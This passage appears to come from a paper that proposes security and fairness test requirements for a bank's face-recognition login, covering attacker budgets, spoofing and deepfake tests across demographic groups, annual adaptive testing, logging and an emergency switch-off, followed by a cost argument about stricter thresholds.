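3. The attacker holds the customer's unlocked phone and has ten photos and one minute of video of her. He knows how the defences work, and he may submit 100,000 pictures to the rented matcher and read the scores. He does not have the model's weights. Two specialists may spend 20 working days and $5,000 on developing an attack. Repeating it on another customer may take up to a day and $200.
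4. He may show the camera anything he can print, display, wear or project, and he may use software to replace the camera's picture. The input may copy the customer, exploit the model or do both. Other requirements cover stolen PINs, coercion and malware that waits for the customer to log in.
5. At the production threshold, the false match rate shall be below 1 in 10,000. No more than 3% of genuine customers' logins shall fail after three tries, and no more than 5% in any group.
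6. The laboratory shall try printed photos, videos on a screen and injected deepfakes on 630 volunteers, with 105 in each of six groups defined by sex and three ranges of skin tone. Each kind of attack may succeed against at most two volunteers in total and one in any group.
7. Outside specialists with the means in clause 3 shall search for the best attack they can find. They shall then try it, unchanged in method, on 93 new volunteers. It may succeed against at most one.
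8. The bank shall repeat all tests when the matcher or liveness check changes or the threshold falls, and test each new type of camera before supporting it. If only the threshold rises, it shall repeat the tests in clause 5. It shall repeat clause 7 at least once a year.
9. The bank shall record the model version, scores and result of every login for 90 days, and trace every reported account takeover to the login that allowed it.
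10. The bank shall publish a contact for vulnerability reports, reply within two working days and try to reproduce each attack within ten.
11. The bank shall be able to switch off face login within one hour, for one phone model or for everyone, and require the registered key and PIN instead. It shall practise this twice a year.

If a product meets the limits in clause 6, the bank can be 95% confident that each of those attacks works on fewer than 1% of customers, and on fewer than 5% in any one group, provided the volunteers resemble its customers. Clause 7 supports only a 5% limit, with no separate figures for groups, because each fake costs much more.

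### Stricter or looser?

The cost of testing against a stricter limit depends on the price of each fake. Testing 3,000 people to support a limit of 0.1% costs $30,000 in materials if each fake costs $10, but $600,000 if each costs $200. A strict limit is therefore affordable for cheap attacks, which are also the ones criminals are known to use.

A stricter bank could also give the specialists in clause 7 the model's weights to develop a white-box attack. The supplier may object that its product could then fail because of an attack nobody outside the company could develop. This objection is weaker when many banks rent the same matcher, because one leak of the weights would expose them all.

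The main argument for looser limits is that stricter ones wrongly reject more customers. Suppose a bank has a million customers who each log in 20 times a month, and a stricter setting raises the share of failed logins by one percentage point, adding 200,000 failures a month. If one in a hundred leads to a support call that costs $5, the bank pays $10,000 a month. Suppose the same setting cuts the success rate of optimised fakes from 5% to 1%, and each break-in costs $1,000. With 500 such attacks a month, it prevents 20 break-ins and saves $20,000. On these invented figures, the stricter setting saves more than it costs if there are more than 250 attacks a month.

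Besides generating support calls, the extra failures may fall mostly on one group. Vassilev and colleagues note that making a model more robust can conflict with treating groups fairly. Customers whom the matcher often rejects will also type their PIN more often in public, where a thief can watch.

No public case shows criminals using optimised fakes against such logins, so a bank today has little reason to reject many more genuine customers to stop these attacks. It has more reason to pay for the adaptive test every year, because the test inconveniences no customers and would show when such an attack had become cheap enough to justify a stricter setting.
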